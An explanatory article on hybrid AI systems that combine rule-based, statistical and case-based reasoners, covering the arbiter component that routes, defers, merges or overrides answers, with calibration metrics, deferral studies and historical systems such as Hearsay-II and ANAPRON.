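# Choosing between different kinds of reasoner inside one AI system, and what it means for oversight

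## Three kinds of reasoner and the component that chooses between them

Some AI systems contain several components that can each answer the same question in different ways. One may apply written rules, another may use a model trained on data, and a third may draw on a library of past cases. Engineers combine these methods because they tend to fail on different questions. Since the answers can disagree, the system also needs a component that decides which answer to use. This design affects oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, test, correct and stop a system. People have more parts to inspect, including the deciding component, which a single model does not have, but some of the parts are simpler than one large model would be.

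In an invented example, a bank customer orders a transfer of 4,200 euros to someone she has never paid before, and the bank's screening system must release the payment or hold it. The rule engine finds no applicable rule, because the payee is not on the blocked list and the amount is below the limit that would trigger a hold. A classifier gives the transfer a fraud score of 0.72. The most similar case in the library of past transfers, with a similarity of 0.81, was legitimate.

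Each of these three components is a reasoner, a component that can produce an answer to the task by itself.

The rule engine is a symbolic reasoner, which derives answers from explicit rules or logic, as a theorem prover does. Where a rule applies, the engine treats identical transfers the same way, and the derivation explains the answer by showing the rule, the facts that satisfied it and the conclusion. The weakness of this approach is that rules don't cover every case. Van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, point out that collecting rules from experts is expensive and error-prone, that discrete rules handle exceptions and noisy data badly, and that the number of possible derivations can explode. Language models can now draft some of the rules once written by experts, though *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) cautions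 that these models hallucinate and lack the strict guarantees of logic. In the bank's case the engine has returned nothing, which is different from returning "legitimate". A rule language can keep true, false and unknown apart, and a designer who has the system release transfers whose status is unknown is making a decision about fraud that isn't written in any rule.

A statistical reasoner, such as a classifier or a language model, learns its behaviour from data. It can pick up regularities that nobody has written down, for example a combination of hour, amount and new payee, and it has done best on noisy material like images and speech. According to van Harmelen and ten Teije, it needs large training sets, often performs badly on a task only slightly different from the one it learned, and can produce very different outputs for similar inputs. It is also hard to extract a chain of reasons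 that a person could follow, so without further tools the bank's analyst receives little more than the number 0.72.

The library belongs to a case-based reasoner, which finds similar past cases and adapts their solutions. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) defines a case as a triple C = (P, S, R), where P is the problem as a list of features, S is the solution and R is its result. A new transfer has a P but no S or R yet. The reasoner retrieves similar cases, reuses their solutions, revises the proposed solution if its result is wrong, and retains the solved case. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) credits this four-step cycle to Aamodt and Plaza. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) notes that physicians work in much the same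 way when they refer to earlier patients.

A case-based reasoner can work where nobody has a general rule, and the explanation it gives is a past case that the analyst can compare with the new one. How useful that comparison is depends on the similarity measure. A score of 0.81 may rest on the amount and the hour when the fraud lies in the payee. The case library also needs upkeep, because it fills up with poor and duplicate cases if every case is kept.

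The bank now has an empty result and two numbers, 0.72 and 0.81, that are on different scales. The 0.81 measures how similar two transfers are, not the probability that the new one is honest. Some component has to turn these three outputs into one decision.

### The arbiter and its four jobs

The component that chooses between reasoners is called the arbiter. It decides which reasoner runs, whose answer the system uses, or how the answers are combined. An arbiter that picks one reasoner is a selector. Its work can take four forms. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) includes current examples of all four in its catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with executable rules, drawn largely from applications already in use.

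Engineers call an arbiter a router or a gate when it chooses before any reasoner runs, using only the input. The bank's router might send every transfer to a new payee straight to the classifier. In a medical triage system that Handschuh and colleagues describe, only the careful judgements about emergency signs go to the stronger language model. Choosing early means the system doesn't have to run every reasoner, but the router cannot take their answers into account. It would send the customer's transfer to the classifier even if a rule covered it.

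The component can also choose after seeing an answer. The bank runs the rule engine first and passes the transfer on only if no rule applies. Passing a case from one reasoner to another, or to a person, is called deferral. Handschuh and colleagues give a small program for university admissions in which the rules decide two of three files. The third goes to a language model for an assessment and then to an admissions officer, who receives the assessment as a note and makes the decision. They insist that the trigger for deferral should be an unknown, a conflict, or a measured precision for that model on that task, and never the model's own confidence. Other designs use different triggers. Early systems that combined rules with past cases used a fixed order of precedence, and an architecture called SOFAI compares the expected gain from a slower reasoner with the resources it would use.

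The arbiter's third job is to merge the answers or scores of several reasoners into one result. The catalogue's example is a payment desk with three outcomes, declared in order of increasing caution as release, hold and block. The arbiter takes the strictest verdict from any source and counts a missing answer as a hold. Under that policy, getting no answer from the rule engine would be enough to make the bank hold the customer's transfer, even if the classifier had returned a low score.

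A hackathon entry gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of such a merger. Its developers tested an invoice-paying agent on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. The language model alone paid 178 of those 300 and the code checks alone paid 89, while the strict combination paid none. The combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On another set, which the developers ran blind before they added later checks, the model alone wrongly paid 337 out of 600, the code checks 174 and the combination 29. This second result is probably the safer guide to how the combination would handle new invoices.

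Finally, an arbiter can override a reasoner's complete answer by refusing or replacing it. In the catalogue's version, a language model proposes an action and the rules either allow it or block it with a reason. For example, an agent whose task is to tell an applicant which documents she needs is allowed to look up the requirements and reply to her. If it proposes to send her an offer of admission, the rules block the action because nobody authorised it for that task. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes related systems in which a symbolic verifier checks a language model's output and intervenes when the output fails a specification. A verifier need not be able to solve the task. If it can recognise a bad plan but can't produce a good one, it is an arbiter but not a reasoner.

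One system can do several of these jobs. The bank might route payments by type, defer when no rule applies, and still let a blocked-payee rule override any result.

Many hybrid systems do none of them. In a plain pipeline, each component performs a fixed step and passes its output to the next. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DeepProbLog, which adds handwritten numbers by first recognising the digits and then doing the sum. In van Harmelen and ten Teije's account, the Go program AlphaGo is also a pipeline, in which a learned component evaluates board positions and a classical tree search uses the evaluations to find a move. Both systems mix learning with explicit search or logic, but neither has rival answers to choose between. If the bank used a language model to read the amount off a scanned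 invoice and a rule engine to compare it with the limit, the two would do different tasks, so the system would not need to choose between them.

### Blackboard systems

The separate control component comes from blackboard systems, especially Hearsay-II, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes three parts of the system.

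The blackboard is a shared workspace that holds hypotheses about the utterance at several levels, from sound segments through syllables and words to phrases. Each hypothesis has a credibility rating. The knowledge sources are independent specialist programs, each with a condition and an action. One creates word hypotheses when syllables appear, another tries to parse word sequences, and another predicts which words could come next. They never call each other. Instead, when a change on the blackboard satisfies a knowledge source's condition, that source's action joins a queue.

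The third part is the scheduler. Usually far more actions are waiting than the machine can run, so the scheduler estimates how useful each one would be from the hypotheses that triggered it, a short description of the changes it is likely to make, and the overall state of the blackboard. It runs the action with the highest priority and then recalculates. Most knowledge sources contribute only a fragment of an interpretation, so they are not reasoners in the full sense used here. But the scheduler already acts as an arbiter, because it is separate from the knowledge sources and decides which one runs next.

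In one experiment, Hearsay-II had a word-for-word error rate of 29 per cent with the scheduler and 48 per cent when every triggered action ran in turn, and the scheduled version took less than half the processing time. At the lower levels, however, scheduling did harm. The word hypotheses built up from sound contained only about three quarters of the words spoken, and the ratings placed a correct word on average between fourth and fifth among about twenty competitors. These ratings were too poor for the scheduler to select reliably, so the developers went back to a fixed sequence for sounds, syllables and words.

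Hearsay-II also performed worse than HARPY, a system from the same university that had no scheduler of this kind. HARPY compiled its knowledge of speech into one large network and searched that. On the same task, it misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences, against 9 per cent for Hearsay-II, and used less computation. Erman and colleagues put this down to HARPY's more efficient and broader search, its better rules for how adjacent words run together, and more thorough tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. They conceded that once people have a satisfactory method for a problem, they can compile it and run it directly, and may no longer need the flexibility of separate specialists. Keeping the knowledge sources separate still let different people write, test and replace them independently.

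Balzer, Erman and colleagues (1980) judged scheduling so complex that in the successor system, *Hearsay-III*, they gave it its own blackboard and knowledge sources. They intended to leave only a very simple base scheduler underneath, which in the easiest case would be a loop that takes the first item from a queue. The component that chose which specialist to run had become a reasoner itself, with its own partial results and its own ways of going wrong. Anyone who wanted to know why a specialist had run now also had to examine the reasoning behind the scheduling.

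### Drawing one system that reasons about another

Van Harmelen and ten Teije's "boxology" is a notation for comparing such designs. Ovals stand for processes, either deductive reasoning or learning, and boxes stand for their inputs and outputs, either symbols or plain data. A pipeline appears as a row of boxes and ovals joined by arrows. The pair checked their set of patterns against more than 50 research papers.

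In the pattern called meta-reasoning for control, a symbolic system reasons about a description of a learning system's state and sends back instructions, such as what to learn next or when to stop. The information passed between the two systems is about a reasoner rather than about the task, as it would be in a pipeline. Van Bekkum and colleagues add an example in which a knowledge base chooses the settings for training a model, inspects how the trained model performs, and adjusts the settings for the next round. The roles can also be reversed, with a learned system guiding a theorem prover's search.

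This is close to an arbiter, but the published examples mostly concern training, and the bank's arbiter has to act on each transfer as it arrives. Handschuh and colleagues found two further gaps when they drew their own patterns in the notation. Its arrows show what flows between components but not which component called which, so they added dashed arrows for requests. A box of symbols also cannot show whether its contents are a proposal, an accepted fact or a refusal. These details matter for the bank's transfer because a diagram with three reasoners feeding one decision would look the same whether the arbiter had merged their answers or discarded two of them.

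### Three questions about any decision

Suppose the bank holds the transfer and the customer complains. Whoever reviews the decision has to find out which reasoner produced it, why the system chose that reasoner, and why the reasoner's answer was to hold the transfer.

A trace should record which components ran, what each returned and which one decided. The payment-desk program in the catalogue, for example, stores the deciding source in a field called "decidedBy". But traces can mislead. Handschuh and colleagues examined a system in which ordinary code rewrote a language model's verdicts before passing them to the rules. The code changed some "unclear" verdicts to a yes or a no, and it recorded a yes when it could not reach the model. Only a note in a text field distinguished the code's verdicts from the model's. They call this failure a silent rule override.

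To find out why the system used that reasoner, the reviewer has to examine the arbiter. If the bank's policy is to use the classifier whenever no rule applies, the reviewer can read the policy and check that no rule applied. But if the arbiter is itself a trained model, the reviewer may find only another score, with no stated reason for the choice.

The last question is about the reasoner again, and the three kinds differ most on it. A rule engine can supply its derivation, and a case-based reasoner can supply the case it used. For a classifier, some systems have a symbolic reasoner construct a justification afterwards from background knowledge. Van Bekkum and colleagues stress that such a justification is unrelated to how the model works internally. For example, the bank could tell the customer that it held her transfer because the payee was new. The payee would indeed be new, but that might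 have had nothing to do with the classifier's 0.72.

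## What the arbiter is told: confidence, similarity and proof

An arbiter receives a reasoner's answer and some signal of how far to rely on it, but usually cannot see how the reasoner reached that answer. Each kind of reasoner supplies a different signal. For the customer's transfer, the bank's arbiter receives 0.72 from the classifier, 0.81 from the case library and an empty result from the rule engine. Some systems also check an answer separately before using it.

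### What each signal measures

The classifier's 0.72 is an estimate, learned from past data, of the chance that the transfer is fraudulent. A language model can supply a similar number, either from the probabilities of the words in its answer or by stating a confidence when asked. Typed decision models, which appeared in 2026, take a question and a list of options and return only a probability for each option. TypeSafe, which makes one called Jev, wrote that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this on short user requests in Portuguese. They found that 724 of Jev's 728 answers at 1.00 were correct, and the score did not distinguish the four wrong answers from the rest. Jev rounds to two decimals, so a score of 1.00 can mean any probability from 0.995 up, and the result is compatible with good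 calibration in that range.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that the old solution fits the new case. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) examines caches that reuse a language model's stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. This is case-based reasoning without the adaptation step. A question about pausing a subscription and one about cancelling it score as highly similar but need different answers. With the similarity threshold at 0.80, the cache gave a wrong answer to 11.4 per cent of requests in a set of conversational prompts and to 34.3 per cent in a set of short search queries. The tests on the two sets used different software to compute similarity, so 0.80 may not have meant the same thing in both.

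A rule engine's "unknown" verdict can have several causes. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a checker that compares an AI application's text with a formal policy. Besides valid and invalid, AWS lists results for text that is too complex, text with an ambiguous translation into logic, and text with no translation. It also lists "impossible", which can mean that the policy's own rules conflict, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*. An arbiter that treats these last four results as "unknown" cannot distinguish a contradiction in the rules from a check that hit a time limit.

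Even a definite verdict covers only the formal version of the question. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the checker returns valid or invalid only when its confidence in the translation reaches a threshold set by the user, so a confidence score determines whether the arbiter gets a logical verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes translations that reverse a comparison, turning "greater than" into "less than", and still get the same verdict from the solver as a correct translation. If someone entered the bank's transfer limit with the comparison reversed, the rule engine would apply the wrong rule without making any logical error. *FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes checking the translation itself, with "abstain" as a separate verdict for inconclusive checks.

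An external check can be wrong too. In Xin and Abouelseoud's cache, a small model, the verifier, checked stored answers in a middle band of similarity before the cache used them. A perfect verifier would let the cache answer up to 20.6 percentage points more of the conversational requests and 27.9 points more of the search queries at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf verifier gained at most 3.1 points on the conversational requests, and on the search queries it did worse than raising the similarity threshold. After training on labelled examples from each dataset, the verifier beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings tested, by at most 6.9 points.

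### Putting 0.72 and 0.81 on one scale

The bank's two numbers are on different scales, and the 0.72 is a reason to hold the transfer while the 0.81 is a reason to release it. The arbiter can't decide by taking the larger number, but the bank can look up how often each reasoner was right when it produced a similar number.

The following figures are invented. The bank finds 400 past transfers to new payees with a classifier score between 0.70 and 0.74. Of these, 120 were fraudulent, so holding such transfers was right 30 per cent of the time. It also finds 500 transfers whose closest past case was legitimate, with a similarity between 0.79 and 0.83. Of these, 460 were legitimate, so releasing them was right 92 per cent of the time. The classifier score of 0.72 becomes 0.30, and the similarity of 0.81 becomes 0.92. Both numbers now give the share of past cases in which the reasoner's answer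 was correct.

How reassuring the 92 per cent is depends on how often transfers to new payees are legitimate. If 96 per cent are, a transfer with this kind of match is slightly less likely than average to be legitimate, while the classifier's score raises the chance of fraud from 4 per cent to 30. Neither rate describes this transfer, which has both a high fraud score and a legitimate match. To estimate its risk, the bank would need past transfers with the same combination, and it may have very few.

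An observed rate can also be weighed against costs. Brom and Weigang show that if a review costs r and an unreviewed error costs e, a calibrated model minimises cost by acting without review only when its confidence exceeds 1 − r/e. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.90, and the library's 0.92 would be enough to release the transfer. If an error costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 0.99, and a person should review the transfer.

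Engineers often fit a curve from score to rate of being right instead of counting cases in bands. A caching method called vCache fits one for each stored answer. Xin and Abouelseoud reimplemented it and found that it kept errors well below the target but reused answers for less than 4 per cent of requests, because few stored answers collected enough observations. Another approach calculates confidence from the outcomes of the retrieved cases. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) found that on fraud data this mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own confidence did. The system had to retrieve about 20 cases, so the bank would need more than its single closest match.

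Evidence is mixed on whether a conversion still holds when the data change. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) fitted a two-parameter correction to one year's human judgements of search results, and the correction also worked on another year's. But *TypedBench* (2026) found that the same model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so each question needs its own correction. Scores also differ greatly between models. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) set thresholds for two models to reject requests that matched none of the options, while wrongly rejecting at most 5 per cent of the others. On one task the threshold was 0.9999 for the first model and 0.06 for the second. If the bank replaced its classifier and kept the old conversion, the arbiter would get the wrong rates.

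The bank must also decide what counts as a correct answer. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache and pointed out that its error limit applies to disagreement with the language model whose answers it stores. When the reused answers were compared with the correct ones, 62 to 92 per cent were wrong, because the language model had been wrong too. A bank that counts every transfer its analysts released as legitimate would have the same problem.

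### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 per cent should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

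Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

AUROC is the probability that the confidence of a right answer, C⁺, is higher than that of a wrong one, C⁻. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC to compare confidence signals that are on different scales, because only the order of the scores matters. The bank could compute it for similarities without converting them first.

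A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give an arbiter no way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A reports 0.8 for every answer, so its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B reports 0.95 for 70 answers, all of them right, and 0.5 for the other 30, of which 10 are right. Its ECE is worse, at 0.085, but its AUROC is 0.94.

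Suppose the arbiter can pass 30 answers to a reviewer who never makes mistakes. With model A, it has to choose at random and catches 6 of the 20 errors on average, which raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent. With model B, it passes on the 30 answers at 0.5, catches every error and reaches 100 per cent.

Recalibrating a model's confidence doesn't help much in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that developers can often correct calibration after training, while better sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 had an average confidence of 0.973 on 554 decisions but got 53 per cent of them right. Rescaling cut its ECE from 0.442 to 0.157 but left its AUROC about the same, 0.623 compared with 0.644.

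When a model has low sensitivity, withholding its uncertain answers also removes many correct ones, even if the model is well calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25 per cent of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding enough uncertain answers to bring errors down to 5 per cent also removed 52 per cent of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28 per cent.

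The threshold itself is another source of error. A common method is to take the lowest threshold that reaches the target accuracy on a sample of labelled cases. Because the sample accuracy only just reaches the target, the true accuracy falls short about half the time. Brom and Weigang allowed a threshold to miss the target in 5 per cent of samples, but this method exceeded that limit in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a stricter statistical procedure, stayed within the limit in all 190, but it leaves more work for people. With a 99 per cent accuracy target on the Portuguese requests, Jev decided 338 of every 1,000 cases alone under this procedure, compared with 848 under the common method. Even the stricter thresholds depend on the data used to set them. One set on English requests met a 95 per cent target in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

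### The System Switch study

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tests how calibration and sensitivity affect an arbiter's choices in the video game Doom. A small, fast model chooses the player's next action, such as attacking an enemy or heading for the exit. The arbiter can pass the decision to a larger language model that reasons before it answers. Both models are statistical reasoners, so the study concerns deferral between reasoners of the same kind.

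Bailo collected 900 questions from 42 games that no model had trained on, 600 about the next command and 300 about the choice of weapon. A program with fixed rules supplied the correct answers. The results below cover the command questions and the five fast models with similar accuracy, none of which had any training on the game.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC within categories | AUROC, options shuffled |
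|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Laya, base | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The two most accurate models had the least informative confidence scores, and the best-calibrated model, Clef-Flash, ranked in the middle on sensitivity. Someone who chose the fast model by accuracy would have picked one of the worst for deciding when to defer.

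The base version of Laya had the highest AUROC, 0.89, but this fell to 0.52, about chance, when Bailo compared only answers to questions in the same category, such as those where the right move was to fight. Laya's confidence was high on fights, where it was right 98 per cent of the time, and low on exits, where it was never right. Its confidence indicated which categories it handled badly, but gave no useful sign of which answers within a category were wrong. An arbiter can still benefit from such a signal if accuracy varies a lot between categories, but a reviewer shouldn't treat low confidence as evidence against a particular answer.

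Bailo then had the reasoning model, Qwen3.6, answer the 30 per cent of questions on which Laya was least confident. Accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.75, close to the 0.76 that a perfect selector would have reached by deferring only Laya's mistakes. Qwen3.6 alone scored 0.69. Selecting questions by confidence gained 0.15 over deferring the same share at random, but it gave no gain for Kev 9B or Strands Decider.

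These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Bailo picked Laya and the 30 per cent rate using the same questions on which he measured the results. When he chose them on half the games and measured on the other half, the gain was 0.13 over random deferral (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.18) and 0.05 over the better of the two models alone (−0.12 to 0.11). Deferral by confidence clearly beat random deferral. It may not have beaten sending every question to the reasoning model, but it had the benefit of calling that model less often.

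The order of the options also affected the results. The game software always listed them in the same order, and the correct one came first in 41 per cent of the command questions. When Bailo shuffled them, Strands Decider's accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.38 and Laya's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72. Laya's gain at 30 per cent deferral halved to 0.07. Across nine models and both orders, a higher AUROC still went with a larger gain from deferral (rank correlation 0.87).

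The system did worse in live play, where Bailo ran 33 three-minute games on one map and no variant reached the exit. The arbiter could now call the reasoning model when confidence stayed low or when the player stopped making progress. In the fuller versions of the system, a plan typically took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the view of the game it was based on. The reasoning model also often mistook ordinary closed doors for locked ones, because its instructions mentioned keys and the game description didn't indicate which doors were locked.

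As a control, Bailo kept the same triggers but replaced the reasoning model with a fixed command to explore. With the typed-decisions Laya as the fast model, the control covered as much of the map as the full system and opened slightly more doors (9.7 per game versus 8.0). The player died more often with the control (2.7 times per game versus 1.3), but with three games per variant, that difference could be chance.

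The answer key helps explain why good results on the questions did not carry over to play. Its rules never count exploring, retreating or waiting as correct, although the player often needed to explore. "Accuracy" in the study means agreement with those rules, and a sensible player could disagree with them. One game and one such key are enough to show that accuracy, calibration and sensitivity do not always go together in the same set of models, but not to estimate how much a bank would gain from deferral.

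### Stronger results for deferral by uncertainty

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, had more success with complete tasks. Their agent uses a small language model by default and passes individual steps to a large one, so here too both reasoners are statistical. The best of their uncertainty signals was based on perplexity:

u = −(1/L) Σ log p(token)

The score u is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up the proposed action. If u exceeds a threshold, the large model chooses the action. The threshold was set on 100 practice episodes so that the agent would call the large model about five times per episode.

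On its own, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. With deferral to GPT-5.2 on about 15 per cent of steps, the rate rose to 80.8 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone. Deferring to another large model, Qwen3-480B, gave 79.0 per cent for $15.39, while that model alone gave 79.3 per cent for $52.44. These results didn't require especially accurate uncertainty signals. In a separate check on 2,411 steps, the signals' AUROC for spotting bad actions was about 0.7, with GPT-5.2 judging which actions were bad.

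But random deferral to GPT-5.2 reached 77.0 per cent, so most of the improvement came from calling a stronger model occasionally, whatever the trigger. Using the uncertainty signal to decide when to defer added 3.8 points. In MiniGrid, a navigation task, deferral raised success from 85.5 to 95.0 per cent, still below GPT-5.2's 99.0. In ALFWorld, most of the calls came late in an episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model grows more uncertain as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. The signal may therefore come too late to prevent the failure.

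The most favourable result comes from a task with single decisions. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to judge which of two AI responses was better and sent the pairs it was less confident about to GPT-6. They fixed the confidence threshold before testing the system on 1,610 new pairs. It sent 31 per cent of them to GPT-6, was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, and cost 41 per cent as much. On two new sets of harder questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74 per cent of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

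Deferral worked here partly because GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that Jev got wrong with confidence below 0.6. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early studies of these models, concludes that the benefit of deferral depends on how much the two models' mistakes differ. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, deferral corrects few of them, however well the arbiter chooses which cases to pass on.

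Li and colleagues also found a task on which the confidence signal was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498. When Jev had to spot false statements in general prose without a reference text, it agreed with the human labels only 53.5 per cent of the time, yet its average confidence was 0.91. Failures like this support the rule of Handschuh and colleagues that a model's own confidence should never trigger deferral, although the same model's confidence had worked well on the paired responses. An arbiter given only the 0.91 cannot determine whether the signal is reliable on the current task, so somebody has to check it against labelled cases from that task.

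## Fixed orders of precedence between rules, cases and models

An arbiter can also choose between reasoners by following a fixed order instead of comparing confidence scores. Its designer decides in advance which reasoner goes first and when to pass the case to another, such as when the rule engine returns "unknown" or there is no similar past case. The order is usually short enough for a reviewer to read before the system runs. It reflects the designer's assumption about which reasoner is likely to be right, and the designers of the early systems made different assumptions.

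### Early systems that combined rules and cases

CABARET, which Rissland and Skalak described in 1991, dealt with when a taxpayer can deduct home office expenses under income tax law. It had one reasoner that applied rules from the statute and another that argued from precedents. According to Hunt and Miles (1994), in *Hybrid case-based reasoning*, each could run alone, and a separate controller used heuristics to give them tasks. Golding and Rosenbloom (1995), in *Improving Accuracy by Combining Rule-based and Case-based Reasoning*, cite one of these heuristics, which was to look for cases that discredit a rule if it fires with an undesired conclusion.

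"Undesired" here means unwelcome to the user, because CABARET gathered arguments for one side of a dispute. If a rule denied the deduction to a taxpayer the system was supporting, the controller started a search for precedents against the rule. The controller decided only which reasoner ran next. CABARET reported the evidence from both reasoners and left people to settle any conflict. Another legal system, IKBALS II, used a narrower trigger. It started with the rules and used cases only when no further rule could interpret a vague term.

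CASEY, Koton's 1988 system for diagnosing heart failure, tried past cases before its causal model. It looked for a similar earlier patient and adapted the causal explanation of that patient's illness to the new patient. Hunt and Miles explain that if the library had no suitable case, CASEY used the causal model to work out a diagnosis from first principles. It then saved the new explanation as a case.

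The reason for this order was speed. Golding and Rosenbloom report that CASEY's answers from cases usually matched those the causal model would have produced, and arrived about a hundred times faster. That agreement is weak evidence that the answers were correct, because the cases were records of the model's earlier work. An error in the causal model could enter the case library with an explanation and stay there after someone corrected the model.

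If the bank used CASEY's order, it would release the customer's transfer because the library contains a similar legitimate case. No other reasoner would run, so the arbiter would not receive the classifier's output of 0.72.

CELIA, a system that learned car repair by watching an expert mechanic, also put cases before general knowledge, but its designer chose this order because the cases were more reliable. They recorded what the expert had done, while the system's general knowledge was that of a novice and contained mistakes. Someone reviewing a system with this order needs to know whether the cases come first for reliability or for speed, since a reasoner chosen for speed may need checking against the slower one from time to time.

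Other designers separated planning the work from doing it. In BOLERO, a case-based planner directed a rule-based system, so past cases influenced which rules ran, but the rules still produced the answer. Christodoulou and Keravnou-Papailiou (1998), in *Metareasoning and meta-level learning in a hybrid knowledge-based architecture*, went further with a control unit, the metareasoner, which coordinates several problem solvers that can do the same subtask. It plans a strategy at the start, adapts it when new events occur, and learns from experience to do this more efficiently. They demonstrated it with a prototype for breast cancer histopathology, the examination of tissue samples.

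This flexibility makes the choice of reasoner harder to reconstruct. To find out why CASEY used its causal model, a reviewer only has to check whether the library had a suitable case at the time. With a metareasoner that learns, the reviewer also needs to know what it had learned by then and which events had changed its plan.

### ANAPRON: rules first, unless a case contradicts them

Golding and Rosenbloom measured the effect of such an order in ANAPRON, a system that pronounces surnames. Surnames suit this design because people know good pronunciation rules, but the rules have many exceptions. At each step, a rule proposes an action, such as turning a letter into a particular sound. ANAPRON then searches its library for names on which the same rule was wrong. If one of them is a compelling analogy, it takes the action from that case; otherwise it follows the rule.

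An analogy is compelling if it passes this test:

s ≥ s₀ and a ≥ a₀ and (g ≥ g₀ or s ≥ s₊)

Here s is the similarity between the new problem and the old case. To calculate a and g, the system turns the features that the two problems share into a temporary rule and tests it on the other stored cases covered by the original rule. The accuracy a is the share of matching cases in which the temporary rule is right. The significance g is one minus the probability of doing that well by chance. The other symbols are thresholds, and the highest, s₊, lets a nearly identical case override the rule even when there are too few other cases for a meaningful check.

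Golding and Rosenbloom illustrate the test with a toy example from car insurance. One rule treats students as attentive drivers. The applicant, Smith, is a 21-year-old student who lives in the same fraternity house as Johnson, an earlier client for whom the rule was wrong. Their records match on five fields, and s₀ is 4. The temporary rule, "people with these five features are inattentive", applies to four stored students and is correct for three, so a is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.66.

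Of the ten students in the library, 40 per cent were inattentive. The significance test excludes Johnson because the temporary rule came from his case, which leaves three matching students, two of them inattentive. The probability of finding at least two by chance is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, so g is 0.648. This exceeds the threshold g₀ of 0.50, so the case overrides the rule, and Smith's risk rises from low to medium. The threshold is lenient because it accepts a pattern that chance alone would produce up to half the time, provided the analogy passes the other tests.

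The full system had 619 rules for turning letters into sounds, 29 rules for stress, and a library of 5,000 surnames. Golding and Rosenbloom tested it on 400 names that were not in the library and varied the number of rules and cases:

| Rules | Acceptable without cases | Acceptable with 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Default rules only | 19% | 36% |
| All rules | 56% | 68% |

Combining rules and cases did better than using either alone. With the full set of rules, adding the first 1,000 cases raised accuracy from 56 to 65 per cent, and adding the next 4,000 raised it by only three more points. Golding judged all the pronunciations himself and said he was unusually harsh.

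In a separate comparison, 14 listeners rated pronunciations of 400 names, some of which were in ANAPRON's library. They accepted 86 per cent of ANAPRON's pronunciations, compared with 89 to 93 per cent for three commercial systems and 67 and 78 per cent for two versions of NETtalk, a neural network. Golding and Rosenbloom attribute the commercial systems' lead to better rules and larger dictionaries, an advantage that combining two mediocre reasoners did not overcome.

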